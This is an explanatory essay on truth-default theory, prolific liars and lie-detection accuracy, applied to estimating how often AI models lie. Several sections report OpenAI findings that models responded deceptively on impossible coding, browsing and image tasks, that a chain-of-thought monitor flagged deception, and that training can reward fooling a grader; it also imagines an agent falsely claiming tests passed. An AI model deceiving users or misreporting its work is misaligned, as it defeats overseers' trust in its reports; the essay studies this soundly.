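# Truth-default theory, prolific liars and truth bias in estimates of AI lying

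## What truth-default theory claims

Truth-default theory is about how people lie and why others so seldom notice. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher now at the University of Oklahoma, published it in 2014. It holds that people mostly tell the truth, that a few people tell most of the lies, and that listeners believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. The theory concerns human conversation, but the same questions arise when people estimate how often an AI system lies.

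In the system card (the safety report published with a release) for its August 2025 GPT-5 models, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, compared with about 4.8% for an older model, o3. Both are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text and so answer questions. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Researchers often use a model judge for this kind of labelling, which is a language model instructed to mark each response as honest or as a lie. For example, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) compared four language models as judges of 700 statements from published deception datasets.

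The 2.1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as deception, which conversations it looked at and how often the monitor was wrong. It would also help to know whether the flagged responses were spread across many kinds of request or came mostly from a few. Levine and his colleagues have spent decades studying similar questions about human lying.

### Where the theory came from

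Truth bias is a judge's tendency to call messages honest whether or not they are. The idea is older than truth-default theory. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, credits the term to Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who introduced it in 1986. Researchers measure truth bias as the share of judged messages that the judge calls honest, so someone who calls 70 out of 100 statements honest has a truth bias of 70%, however many of the 100 were lies.

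Levine first encountered truth bias as a graduate student. His professor, McCornack, wondered whether a warning would counteract it, and in an experiment published in 1990, the two warned some participants that they might be hearing lies. The warning reduced truth bias but did not remove it. On his web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he at first attributed the bias to flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor record at catching lies.

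He changed his mind about a decade later, when Hee Sun Park identified the veracity effect, the finding that truth-biased judges are right more often about truths than about lies. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), this explained the old experiment, because suspicion makes judges more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the two effects roughly cancel. A habit of believing people therefore gives poor accuracy in a laboratory where half the messages are lies, but fairly good accuracy where nearly everyone is honest. Levine had meant to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory" but replaced "bias" with "default", partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

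Levine wanted to explain why human communication works even though people can barely tell truths from lies better than chance. In *When to believe lies*, he asks the reader to imagine a world where honesty was not the default. Everyone would have to check every incoming statement, and everyone would get bogged down. He argues that believing others by default explains both why communication works and why people are poor at detecting lies. It lets people learn from each other and cooperate with little effort, and they are usually right to believe what they hear because most of it is honest. However, they sometimes believe a liar.

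Levine's *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the first full statement of the theory, presents it as 14 propositions (his website now lists 12) that connect several smaller models. He drew on the psychologist Dan Gilbert's idea that people believe a statement as they take it in, and disbelieve it only afterwards, if at all. He also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners make sense of speech by presuming that the speaker is cooperating. The book-length version, *Duped* (2019), adds 50 studies and experiments.

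Levine acknowledges that he built the theory to fit existing findings, which makes its agreement with them weaker evidence than it looks. But he also says he held the theory back until new research had supported and replicated every major claim. Levine is an author of much of the supporting work in the 2014 article.

### The default and what breaks it

The truth-default is the state in which a listener takes a message as honest, usually without considering that it might be a lie. Levine also includes listeners who considered that possibility, found too little evidence for it, and went back to believing the message.

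The truth-default is easy to confuse with truth bias, but the difference matters for measurement. When an experimenter asks participants whether a message is honest or deceptive, the question raises the possibility of deception and takes them out of the truth-default. They still call most messages honest, which is truth bias. If the theory is right, such experiments understate how much people believe in ordinary life. Levine's favourite illustration is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect confederates, and their accuracy at spotting that particular lie is close to zero. People who label AI responses for lies have also been prompted to consider deception, whereas someone asking a chatbot to plan a holiday probably has not.

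A listener stays in the default until something, which Levine calls a trigger, moves them out of it. For example, a mechanic may tell a driver that her gearbox needs replacing. She may see that he has a motive to lie, because he makes money from the job. He may behave oddly, fidgeting or looking away. His story may contradict itself, or it may conflict with a known fact, such as her receipt for a new gearbox last spring. Or a neighbour may have warned her about the garage. The 2014 article lists these five kinds of trigger and says that there may be others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) briefly restates the theory and stresses that the trigger must be strong.

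The 2014 article summarises three experiments on human statements in which Levine, Kim and Blair tested the first kind, motive. Participants believed almost all confessions but doubted denials more often. This is consistent with listeners considering what the speaker stands to gain, since people seldom have an obvious reason to confess falsely.

A trigger can arouse suspicion without being good evidence of a lie. The clearest case is odd behaviour. People judge each other by demeanour, but according to Levine, seeming honest has little to do with being honest, so people can doubt someone truthful and believe a liar. Comparing a statement with outside facts works much better. Levine reports that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies well after the event, through a confession or evidence that the statement was false. This is mildly encouraging for text from a language model, because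 there are no facial expressions to misread and there is often a record to check the transcript against.

The theory then has two thresholds. When a trigger is strong enough to cross the lower one, the listener becomes suspicious, stops taking the message for granted and looks for evidence. She concludes that the speaker lied only if the evidence crosses the higher threshold. Between the two she is in suspended belief, and Levine thinks that people do not stay there indefinitely. The driver may find the receipt and decide that the mechanic lied, find nothing and gradually go back to trusting him, or get a second opinion that clears him and actively conclude that he was honest. Any of these may happen well after the conversation, for example if she finds the receipt a month later.

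Anyone who labels statements as honest or deceptive has to set a threshold like the theory's higher one. A judge who demands a great deal of evidence before calling a statement a lie will rarely accuse an honest speaker but will miss many liars. Demanding less evidence catches more liars but leads to more false accusations.

Not everyone accepts that belief is a default. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street find that the theory often predicts the same behaviour as the adaptive lie detector account, in which listeners reason from whatever information they have.

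### Why people lie, and how lies are distributed

The theory's central claim about speakers is that people lie for a reason, though Levine makes an exception for psychopathology. The reason is rarely a wish to deceive for its own sake. Levine holds that honest and deceptive messages serve the same goals, and that people turn to deception when the truth hinders those goals. For example, an employee who has finished a report and one who has not both want the manager's good opinion, but only the first can get it by telling the truth. In three experiments by Levine, Kim and Hamel, nearly everyone was honest when the truth suited their goal. When it did not, people often deceived, though some stayed honest.

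OpenAI's tests of its own models show something similar, at least on the surface. It gave them coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, browsing tasks with broken tools, and questions about missing images. In each case the honest reply ("this cannot be done") conflicts with completing the task. gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively to 17% of the coding tasks, 11% of the browsing tasks and 9% of the image questions. For o3 the figures were 47%, 61% and 87%. All of these are well above the 2.1% and 4.8% that the monitor flagged in ordinary conversations.

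OpenAI's explanation is that training can reward a model for fooling a fallible grader. It is debatable whether that amounts to a motive, and Levine's theory doesn't need to settle the question because it is about people. Its narrower prediction, that lies will be concentrated in situations where the truth obstructs the goal someone has set, might also apply to models.

The theory also makes two claims about prevalence. The first is that most people are honest most of the time, and that outright lies are even rarer than other kinds of deception. The second is that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. The evidence comes largely from surveys that ask people about their own lying. The two claims are independent, since lying could be rare and evenly spread, or common and confined to a few people. Together they make averages hard to interpret. If 100 people tell 100 lies in a day, the average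 is one lie each, even if five of them tell 90 of the lies.

### A false statement is not yet a lie

Levine defines a lie as an outright falsehood that the teller knows to be false and does not signal as false to the listener. This excludes jokes and fiction, which are signaled as false, and mistakes, which the teller believes to be true. By his definition, an honest message can be inaccurate or incomplete, as long as it has no deceptive purpose. Deception is broader than lying and also includes omission, evasion and the use of true statements to create a false impression.

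It is hard to establish what a language model knows, and harder still to establish what it knows consciously. A workable alternative is to say that an AI system lies when it presents as true something that contradicts what it can be shown to hold true. Suppose a coding agent reports "all tests passed". The report is an error if the testing tool malfunctioned and returned a pass, but a lie if the agent's log shows that it never ran the tests and its chain of thought notes this.

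Errors and lies can occur at different rates in the same model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of factual mistakes in real use, shows that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses and 22.0% of o3 responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The monitor's deception flag rates were 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% for o3. The samples may differ, so one rate can't be subtracted from the other, but counting every false answer from o3 as a lie would overestimate its rate of lying several times over.

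The 2.1% also includes some behavior other than lying. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, which is close to the definition above. But its categories range from minor to more concerning, and one covers cases where the model decides not to cite sources even though its instructions require them. That may be disobedience, but it is hard to see it as a lie, since in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

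### Reading a lying rate

Even with a settled definition of lying, judges miss some lies and also label some responses as lies that aren't. The table shows an invented case in which a judge labels 100 responses, ten of which are lies.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "honest" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is a lie | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Response is honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

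The **lying rate** is the true share of responses that contain a lie, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The **flag rate** is the share that the judge labels as lies, here 17%. **Sensitivity** is the share of real lies that the judge labels as lies, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of honest responses that the judge labels as honest, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. The judge's truth bias, as defined earlier, is 83%.

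This judge classifies 89 of 100 responses correctly but reports a lie rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%. Because 90 of the responses are honest, even a small chance of a false alarm on each produces nine false alarms, more than the eight lies caught. If all 100 responses were honest, the judge would be expected to flag about ten.

OpenAI's 2.1% is a flag rate. To show how far it can be trusted, OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated a recall (sensitivity) of 84% and a precision of 81%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are deceptive. It differs from specificity. In the table, precision is 8 out of 17, or 47%, even though specificity is 90%. Precision also falls as lies become rarer, even if the judge stays the same, so the 81% from the test set may not hold in ordinary traffic, where lies may be much rarer.

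OpenAI has become more guarded about such figures. In the April 2026 card for a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned that its estimates from representative ChatGPT prompts probably contain "meaningful bias". It gave this warning because the rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking in real conversations differed from the rates when OpenAI reran the model on the same distribution of prompts.

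## How often people lie, and who tells most of the lies

Researchers who count human lies have to make the same choices OpenAI made with its monitor, such as what counts as a lie and which conversations to include. But they cannot read people's thoughts the way the monitor read a chain of thought, so most ask people to report their own lies.

### A week of diaries

The familiar claim that people lie once or twice a day comes from two small diary studies. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to write down every lie they told for a week. Everyone first attended a 90-minute meeting about what to record. The researchers explained that a lie "occurs any time you intentionally try to mislead someone", and told participants to include small lies, non-verbal lies and anything they were unsure about. The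 only exception was answering "fine" to a perfunctory "How are you?" Participants could write "rather not say" instead of revealing what they had lied about, so embarrassing lies still counted.

The students averaged 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. One student out of 77 and six community members out of 70 told no lies during the week. Participants mostly said that their lies were not serious and that they had not planned them much.

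This definition is broader than Levine's because it includes exaggerations and literal truths that mislead. DePaulo and colleagues sorted the lies into types using each liar's own description, but the types were still hard to tell apart. When a trained coder re-sorted 215 of the lies, agreement with the original sorting on the "outright falsehood" label had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People labelling AI responses will probably have similar trouble with borderline cases.

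The diaries also gave a rate of lies per social interaction, which was 0.31 for students and 0.20 for community members. People often repeat this as "one interaction in three", which is too high because participants recorded every interaction of ten minutes or more but recorded shorter ones only if they lied in them. The count therefore left out short honest exchanges, which presumably make up much of an ordinary day. Serota, Levine and Boster, in *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), point out that later diary studies had the same flaw. An analyst would make the same mistake with a chatbot by counting short conversations only when they contained a lie.

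### A thousand Americans on one day

DePaulo and colleagues acknowledged that they had not chosen either sample to represent the population, but their average became the standard figure. To test it on a large cross-section of adults, Serota and colleagues bought space on 30 April 2008 in a commercial internet survey of 1,000 Americans. Their questions on lying came between questions on cat litter and water softeners. The survey company weighted the sample to match the census on age, gender, income and region. However, everyone in the sample had volunteered for the company's panel, and usually only about a fifth of the people the company invites on a given day respond.

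The researchers could not give respondents a 90-minute training session, so they had them read a short passage that defined a lie in almost the same words as the diary study. It also said that lies can be big or small, selfish or protective, and that some are truths with essential details made up or left out. The researchers kept the wording friendly so that respondents would not feel accused.

Respondents then filled in a grid of ten boxes. It had a row each for family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, with one column for lies told face to face and one for lies told in writing, by phone or online. They had to enter the number of lies they had told in the past 24 hours in every box, even if it was zero. The grid helps people remember lies they might otherwise forget, but it may also inflate the total, a risk that Serota and Levine acknowledged in a later paper.

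The average was 1.65 lies a day, close to the diary figure. But the median was zero, and 59.9% of respondents said they had told no lies. Another 32.2% reported between one and five, and 7.9% reported six or more. Half of the lies came from 5.3% of the sample, 53 people who averaged between 15 and 16 lies each. The top 1% of respondents accounted for 22.7% of the lies.

The researchers excluded from these figures an outlier who claimed to have told 134 lies and a respondent who reported none, leaving a final sample of 998. Keeping both would have made the lies look even more concentrated.

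### Whether chance could produce this

Some people will report more lies than others on a given day even if everyone is equally inclined to lie. To see how much of the unevenness is luck, suppose that every respondent lied at random moments at the same underlying rate of 1.65 a day. The number of lies per person would then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, fairly rare events. The probability of telling exactly k lies is

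P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the average rate. With λ = 1.65, the chance of telling no lies is e^(−1.65), or about 19%.

| Lies in the past 24 hours | Expected if everyone lied at random at 1.65 a day | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 5 | 80% | 32.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.7% | 7.9% |

If lies were distributed at random among the 998 people surveyed, about seven would have reported six or more. Instead, 79 did, and about a dozen reported 20 or more, which would essentially never happen by chance.

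Under the same model, the top 5.3% of respondents would have told about 15% of the lies by luck alone. They told 50%, which is a large excess, though measuring it from zero instead of 15% would overstate it.

The test rules out the idea that everyone was lying independently at the same rate on that day. Some people may lie far more than others, or lies may come in bursts, because one lie often needs several more to support it. Someone planning a surprise party, for example, may tell the same false story to ten people on Tuesday and then not lie again until the weekend. A survey of a single day can't distinguish between these explanations.

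### What a longer window shows

The one-day window makes the results harder to interpret at both ends of the distribution. At the honest end, 60% of the American adults reported no lies, yet 76 of the 77 students in the 1996 diary study lied at least once in a week. These findings are more compatible than they seem, because someone who tells three lies a week at random times has a 65% chance of telling none on a given day but only a 5% chance of telling none all week.

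Serota and colleagues checked this by giving their survey to 225 students and asking those who reported no lies in the past 24 hours when they had last told one. Of the students, 28.9% reported no lies, but 92.4% of those who answered the follow-up question had lied within the past week, so most people who report no lies on a given day do lie occasionally.

High counts are a more serious problem for truth-default theory, which claims that a few *people* tell most of the lies. A respondent who reported 15 lies on 30 April might be a habitual liar or an ordinary person having an unusually bad day. To tell which, researchers had to follow the same people for much longer.

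In *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) had 632 university students report their lies every day for 91 days. The students reported 116,366 lies, or about two a day each if nobody skipped a day. About three-quarters of them consistently told few lies, between zero and two a day according to UAB News (2021). The top 1% averaged 17 a day, according to UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024). That average covers three months, so a single bad day cannot explain it.

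The researchers also divided the total variance in daily lie counts into two parts: the variance between people's 91-day averages, and the variance of each person's daily counts around their own average. Differences between people made up about 58% of the total, and differences between one person's days made up about 42%.

A share of 58% means, roughly, that the counts from any two days for the same person correlate at 0.58. If the average person tells two lies a day and someone reports 20 on Monday, the best guess for another day is about 12 (2 + 0.58 × 18). So a one-day survey picks out people who lie more than most, but it exaggerates how much more they lie. This is only a rule of thumb, because UW-La Crosse also reports that prolific liars vary more from day to day than other people.

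Some of the 42% must be chance, since even a person with a steady habit will tell one lie on some days and three on others. The rest comes from what the researchers call good and bad lie days. Markowitz (2022) therefore reserves the term "prolific liar" for people whose lying stays above average over time, and distinguishes them from people who lie prolifically on one occasion.

Lying also looks less concentrated over the longer period. If the top 1% averaged 17 lies a day, they told roughly 8% of all the lies in the 91-day study, compared with 22.7% for the top 1% in the one-day survey. The two samples differ in age and many other ways, so the length of the period may not explain the whole gap. But a longer period should lower the share somewhat, because the top 1% on a single day includes people who usually lie less. A concentration figure therefore means little without the length of the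 period it covers.

The number of lies counted in this study also depended on the definition of a lie. Participants described 88.6% of their lies as little white lies, and UW-La Crosse lists jokes and pranks as the reason for 20%. If most of that 20% were open jokes, which Levine does not count as lies, a stricter count would have been about a fifth lower.

Being asked about their own dishonesty every day for three months could also change how people behave or how carefully they answer. Students are not typical adults either, since younger adults reported more lies than older ones in the 2010 survey. The 91-day study is therefore better evidence about how lying varies than about how much the average adult lies.

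### Where prolific lying begins

The number of prolific liars depends on the cutoff used to define them. In *A Few Prolific Liars*, Serota and Levine (2014) proposed a method for setting the cutoff and tried it on data from a United Kingdom survey that the Science Museum in London commissioned in 2010. The data covered 2,980 adults after they removed the 16- and 17-year-olds.

The museum's questions differed from the American ones. Respondents estimated how many lies they told on an *average* day, so one unusual day mattered less, but the answers depended more on how people see themselves. They gave separate figures for "little white" lies and "big" lies, without being given a definition of a lie. Above five lies, they could choose only 10, 15, 20 or "25+". The averages were 1.66 white lies and 0.41 big lies a day, or 2.08 in total (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

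To separate prolific liars from everyone else, Serota and Levine used the fact that a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. In the full British sample, the variance was about six times the mean. They removed the people with the highest counts, recalculated the ratio, and repeated this until it was close to 1. That happened when only people who told zero to four lies a day were left. They classified the people they had removed, 9.7% of the sample, as prolific liars.

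The prolific liars averaged about nine lies a day. Based on the reported figures, they told about 43% of all the lies and roughly two-thirds of the big ones. They also reported more serious consequences, with 13.1% having lost a job because of lying, compared with 1.5% of everyone else.

Serota and Levine conclude that prolific liars are a distinct population. The method can't really establish that, because it will produce a cut-off in any sample where the variance starts out above the mean. Removing the highest counts eventually brings the ratio of variance to mean down to 1, even if people range smoothly from very honest to very dishonest. Serota and Levine also report that the remaining everyday liars fit a Poisson curve closely, which is better evidence, although the fit uses only five points (zero to four lies).

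For the American data, the method gave a cut-off of three lies a day. By that definition, about 17% of the sample were prolific liars, and they told about 80% of the lies. The better-known summary of the same data is that 5% of people told half the lies. Both are correct, but "a few prolific liars" suggests a smaller group than one person in six.

Comparing the results with chance is more informative than using a cut-off. For five samples, the table shows the share of lies told by the most frequent liars and the share they would have told by chance, based on a Poisson distribution with the same average as the sample. It includes two studies that Serota and colleagues reanalysed, the student half of the 1996 diaries and a diary study by George and Robb in which 25 people recorded their lies on handheld devices.

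| Sample | Period | Most frequent liars | Their share of all lies | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | One day | 5.3% | 50% | 15% |
| UK adults | "Average" day | 9.7% | 43% | 23% |
| US students (survey) | One day | 5.8% | 22% | 14% |
| US students (1996 diaries) | One week | 9% | 26% | 14% |
| George and Robb | One week | 12% | 27% | 23% |

In every sample, lies are more concentrated among a few people than chance would produce, but the size of the excess varies a great deal. It is clear in the two large surveys of adults, smaller in the student samples, and slight in George and Robb's study. Serota and colleagues are right that lying is skewed in all of these studies, but the finding that 5% of people told half the lies comes from one survey on one day.

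Researchers have also found the skew in other countries. Levine's web page *A Few Prolific Liars*, which shares its title with the 2014 paper, lists 2021 replications in Japan by Daiku, Serota and Levine and in South Korea by Park, Serota and Levine. Serota and Levine co-wrote both papers, so neither is fully independent. Levine also lists a study by Debey and colleagues, who replicated the pattern without him and won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that sounds funny at first. He writes that researchers repeatedly find that most people lie about zero to two times a day.

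The shape of the distribution of lies across people seems to vary less between populations than the average rate does. Even within the UK survey, respondents in Northern Ireland averaged 3.50 lies a day and those in England averaged 2.01, although only 83 respondents lived in Northern Ireland.

### Asking liars how much they lie

These findings rely on people telling the truth about how often they lie. Embarrassment should make them report too few lies, and the most dishonest respondents may hide the most. If so, the 60% who reported no lies could include some of the most frequent liars in the sample.

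To check the self-reports in their student survey, Serota and colleagues also asked how many lies other people had told the respondent in the past 24 hours, since people have less reason to be shy about that. The average was 2.79, somewhat higher than the 2.34 lies that students admitted to telling, and the answers were similarly skewed. Serota and colleagues took this as support for the self-reports, but the support is weak because, according to truth-default theory, people rarely notice when someone is lying to them. If so, the students could report only the statements they suspected were lies, which would leave out most of the lies they heard and might include some true statements.

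The more convincing check compares how much people say they lie with how they behave. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, in *Being honest about dishonesty* (2014), surveyed a Dutch sample and again found that most people reported little or no lying. Some respondents then rolled a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and could earn more by misreporting the result. People who had reported more lies in daily life also claimed higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39 according to Serota and Levine.

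That is a moderate correlation, and the true relationship is probably stronger. Someone who claims a six may have cheated or may have rolled one, and this kind of luck weakens any correlation. The result makes it hard to argue that frequent liars mostly pass themselves off as honest in surveys. It is much weaker evidence that the totals are right. If everyone forgot or concealed half of their lies, the correlation would be the same, but the true average would be twice the reported one.

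People rely less on memory when they can check a written record. Scientific American describes a 2014 study in which Madeline Smith and her colleagues asked people to review their 30 most recent text messages. Twenty-three percent of participants said that none of the messages was deceptive, and the vast majority of the rest said that 10% or fewer contained lies. The participants were still judging their own honesty, but they could reread the messages and had a fixed number to count. Chatbot conversations also provide a written record and a fixed number of messages, and someone other than the liar can judge them.

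### When cheating pays

Other researchers, mostly in economics and psychology, give people a chance to earn money by lying and see whether they take it, instead of relying on self-reports. People look much less honest in these experiments than in the surveys.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012), in *Lies in Disguise*, had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers could not catch any individual lying, but they could compare the reports as a whole with the results expected from honest rolls. They estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. One can make this kind of estimate from the share of participants who report the worst-paying number. Honest people roll that number a sixth of the time, and nobody has a reason to claim it falsely, so if only 6.5% report it, about 39% (six times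 6.5%) must be honest.

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies* (2019), combined data from 565 experiments, which had 44,050 participants and used four kinds of task. Die-roll tasks work as described above. In coin-flip tasks, participants win money for reporting one side, for example heads. If 75 people out of 100 report heads, about 25 of them are lying. In matrix tasks, participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, then mark their own work and pay themselves for each grid they claim to have solved. In sender–receiver games, one player knows which option pays better and can send the other player a false message about it.

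About half of the participants lied in sender–receiver games (51%), die rolls (52%) and matrix tasks (48%), and about 30% lied in coin flips.

Most of the lies were modest, though. If a die pays $1 per spot, honest people will claim $3.50 on average, and people who lie as much as they can will claim $6. The actual average in die-roll tasks was equivalent to about $4.25, or 30% of the way from complete honesty to complete dishonesty. In matrix tasks it was only 17% of the way, even though nearly as many people lied. One likely reason is that hardly anyone can solve every grid in the time available, so a maximum claim would look suspicious. That fits the conclusion Abeler and his co-authors drew from their own review of such experiments, that the results make sense only if people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

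The figure of one half may be too high for people in general. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results are more likely to be published. About 77% of the experiments used students, and younger people lied slightly more. In field experiments, 26% of participants lied, compared with 49% in the laboratory. Field researchers used the coin flip more often, which explains part of the gap, but 15 percentage points remained after Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences. In matrix tasks, too, errors can be hard to tell from lies, because a false claim may be an honest miscount.

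Even so, a quarter of people is a lot. Can most people be honest if a quarter to a half will lie for a few dollars?

Experiments and surveys can give different rates of lying because they measure different things. An experimenter puts every participant in a situation where they would gain by lying, and measures how many lie. People mostly lie when the truth doesn't suit them, but most survey respondents will have spent most of their day in situations where it did.

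The experiments are also poorly suited to identifying prolific liars. A person who flips one coin can tell at most one lie about it, so even a very dishonest person adds only one lie to the total. And in most coin-flip and die-roll tasks, the experimenter never learns which individuals lied. These experiments can show that lying under temptation is common, but they provide almost no evidence about how unequally people lie in the rest of their lives.

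Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they count lies but not the situations where a lie would help. If everyone lied in exactly half of those situations, and most people met one a day while a few met thirty, a survey would find a small group telling about 15 lies a day and a majority telling one or none. That is close to what Serota and colleagues found, yet everyone in this example is equally honest. The 91-day study would not reveal that the groups differed only in how often they were tempted. If the same people met thirty such situations every day, perhaps because of their jobs, their lying would show up as a stable difference between people.

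Some evidence suggests that circumstances affect how often people lie. In the UK survey, 11.9% of managers and supervisors were prolific liars, compared with 7.9% of workers. Levine told UAB News that the demands of daily communication "are a big driver" of how honest most people are.

Still, how often people are tempted can't be the whole explanation. In the die-roll task that Halevy and colleagues used, everyone had the same opportunity to cheat, and the people who had reported more lies in daily life still tended to claim more. So frequent liars seem to respond differently to temptation, and they may also differ in how often they face it. We don't know how much each difference contributes, because researchers can't give a large group of people the same temptations in daily life. They can easily do something close to this with language models, by giving several models exactly the same requests.

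## Why people believe what they are told, and what it does to their accuracy

Surveys of lying depend on what liars are willing to admit. Experiments on lie detection mostly avoid that problem, because the experimenter usually knows which statements are lies. Some people record a mixture of true and false statements, and other people watch the recordings and judge whether each statement is honest or a lie.

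DePaulo, who led the 1996 diary study, also co-wrote the standard review of these experiments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. It left out studies where the judges had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the speaker, so the results show how well people can judge a stranger's honesty. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, with a little under a minute for each.

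### Slightly better than guessing

Across 292 groups, judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The middle half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but much of that spread was sampling error.

For 207 of the groups, Bond and DePaulo could also calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies. Judges correctly labelled 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies (the abstract gives 47%). They called about 57% of all statements honest, which is the truth bias. Someone who called a random 57% of statements honest would catch 43% of the lies, so catching nearly 48% takes some skill, though not much.

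One explanation for people's low accuracy in detecting lies is that they look for the wrong signs. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact. The other explanation is that there is very little to see. Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011), and Street (2015), in *ALIED*, reads their results as favouring the second. People tend to rely on the more informative signs in practice, whatever they say they look for, but even those signs are weak.

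Levine adds that most people lie well and a small minority give themselves away. A few such obvious liars would be enough to produce the average accuracy. If one liar in six were obvious and judges guessed about everyone else, they would catch 58% of lies, recognise 50% of truths and score 54% on an even mix (ignoring truth bias). Levine also finds that judges tend to make the same mistakes about the same speakers. He attributes this to smooth liars and awkward honest people, who mislead almost everyone. If so, a panel of judges will not be much more accurate than a single judge.

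Paying people for correct judgments doesn't seem to improve their accuracy much either. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego recorded 200 videos, each describing a news event truthfully or falsely. The researchers rewarded speakers for being convincing and viewers for correctly judging whether the speakers were lying, but the viewers still did little better than chance.

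Judges' accuracy depends somewhat on what they can see and hear, and most of the little information that helps them seems to be in the words. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and there was no significant difference between transcripts and full recordings.

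### The veracity effect

The gap between 61% and 48% is the veracity effect. Levine, Park and McCornack named it in experiments published in 1999, after Park came up with the idea as a master's student at the University of Hawaii. Levine concludes that an average over truths and lies doesn't show how differently judges perform on each, and that an accuracy figure from one mix of truths and lies doesn't apply to another.

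In Bond and DePaulo's data, the effect is closely tied to judges' willingness to accuse. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also recognised fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). Across studies, truth bias was almost uncorrelated with overall accuracy (−0.008). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how readily judges say "lie", and much less in how well they can tell lies from truths. This is what one would expect if more suspicion leads judges to miss fewer lies but mistake more truths for lies.

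Bond and DePaulo attribute the reluctance to a double standard. People excuse their own lies as practical but treat other people's as moral failings, so calling a statement a lie amounts to calling the speaker a liar, which is a serious accusation. Consistent with this, judges believed speakers more often when they had seen them before. Their account also implies that honest people who are anxious to be believed will look like liars. Viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to be believed, but only 47% when they did.

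### The Park–Levine model

In 2001, Park and Levine turned the veracity effect into a formula. Let H be the share of messages that are honest, T the judge's accuracy on truths and L the judge's accuracy on lies. A judge can be right by believing an honest message, which accounts for a share H × T of all judgements, or by rejecting a lie, which accounts for (1 − H) × L. No message is both honest and a lie, so the two shares add up:

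accuracy = H × T + (1 − H) × L

With Bond and DePaulo's figures and an even mix (H = 0.5), this gives 0.5 × 61.3% + 0.5 × 47.6%, or 54.4%. If nine messages in ten are honest (H = 0.9), it gives 0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 47.6%, or about 60%. The judge's accuracy rises because more of the messages are honest, and he judges honest messages correctly more often than lies. His ability to tell truths from lies has not improved.

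The formula can also be written as accuracy = L + H × (T − L). This is a straight line in H with slope T − L, the veracity effect, so accuracy rises with H whenever T is larger than L. The slope can be calculated from truth bias. On an even mix of truths and lies, a judge's truth bias B is the average of T (the share of truths called honest) and 1 − L (the share of lies called honest), so T − L = 2B − 1. A truth bias of 57% therefore gives a slope of about 14 points, and a judge with no bias would have a flat line.

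| Share of messages that are honest | Average judge | Someone who believes everything | Someone who believes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, where 90% of messages are honest, the average judge is right 60% of the time, while a person who believes everything is right 90% of the time. But that person never catches a lie, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge whose job is to catch lies.

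The average judge's precision (the share of accusations that are correct) falls as lies become rarer. It is about 55% when half of speakers lie, and about 12% when only 10% do (H = 0.9). At H = 0.9, the judge correctly accuses 4.8% of all speakers and wrongly accuses 34.8%.

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 judged equal numbers of truths and lies. Levine and his colleagues have therefore run experiments that vary the mix. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) describes three in which people judged speakers during live conversations, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they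 knew the speaker.

This evidence is good but narrower than it may seem. If T is larger than L and both stay the same, accuracy has to rise in a straight line, so the experiments really test whether T and L stay the same when the mix changes. T and L might change if judges knew, or could work out, how many liars to expect.

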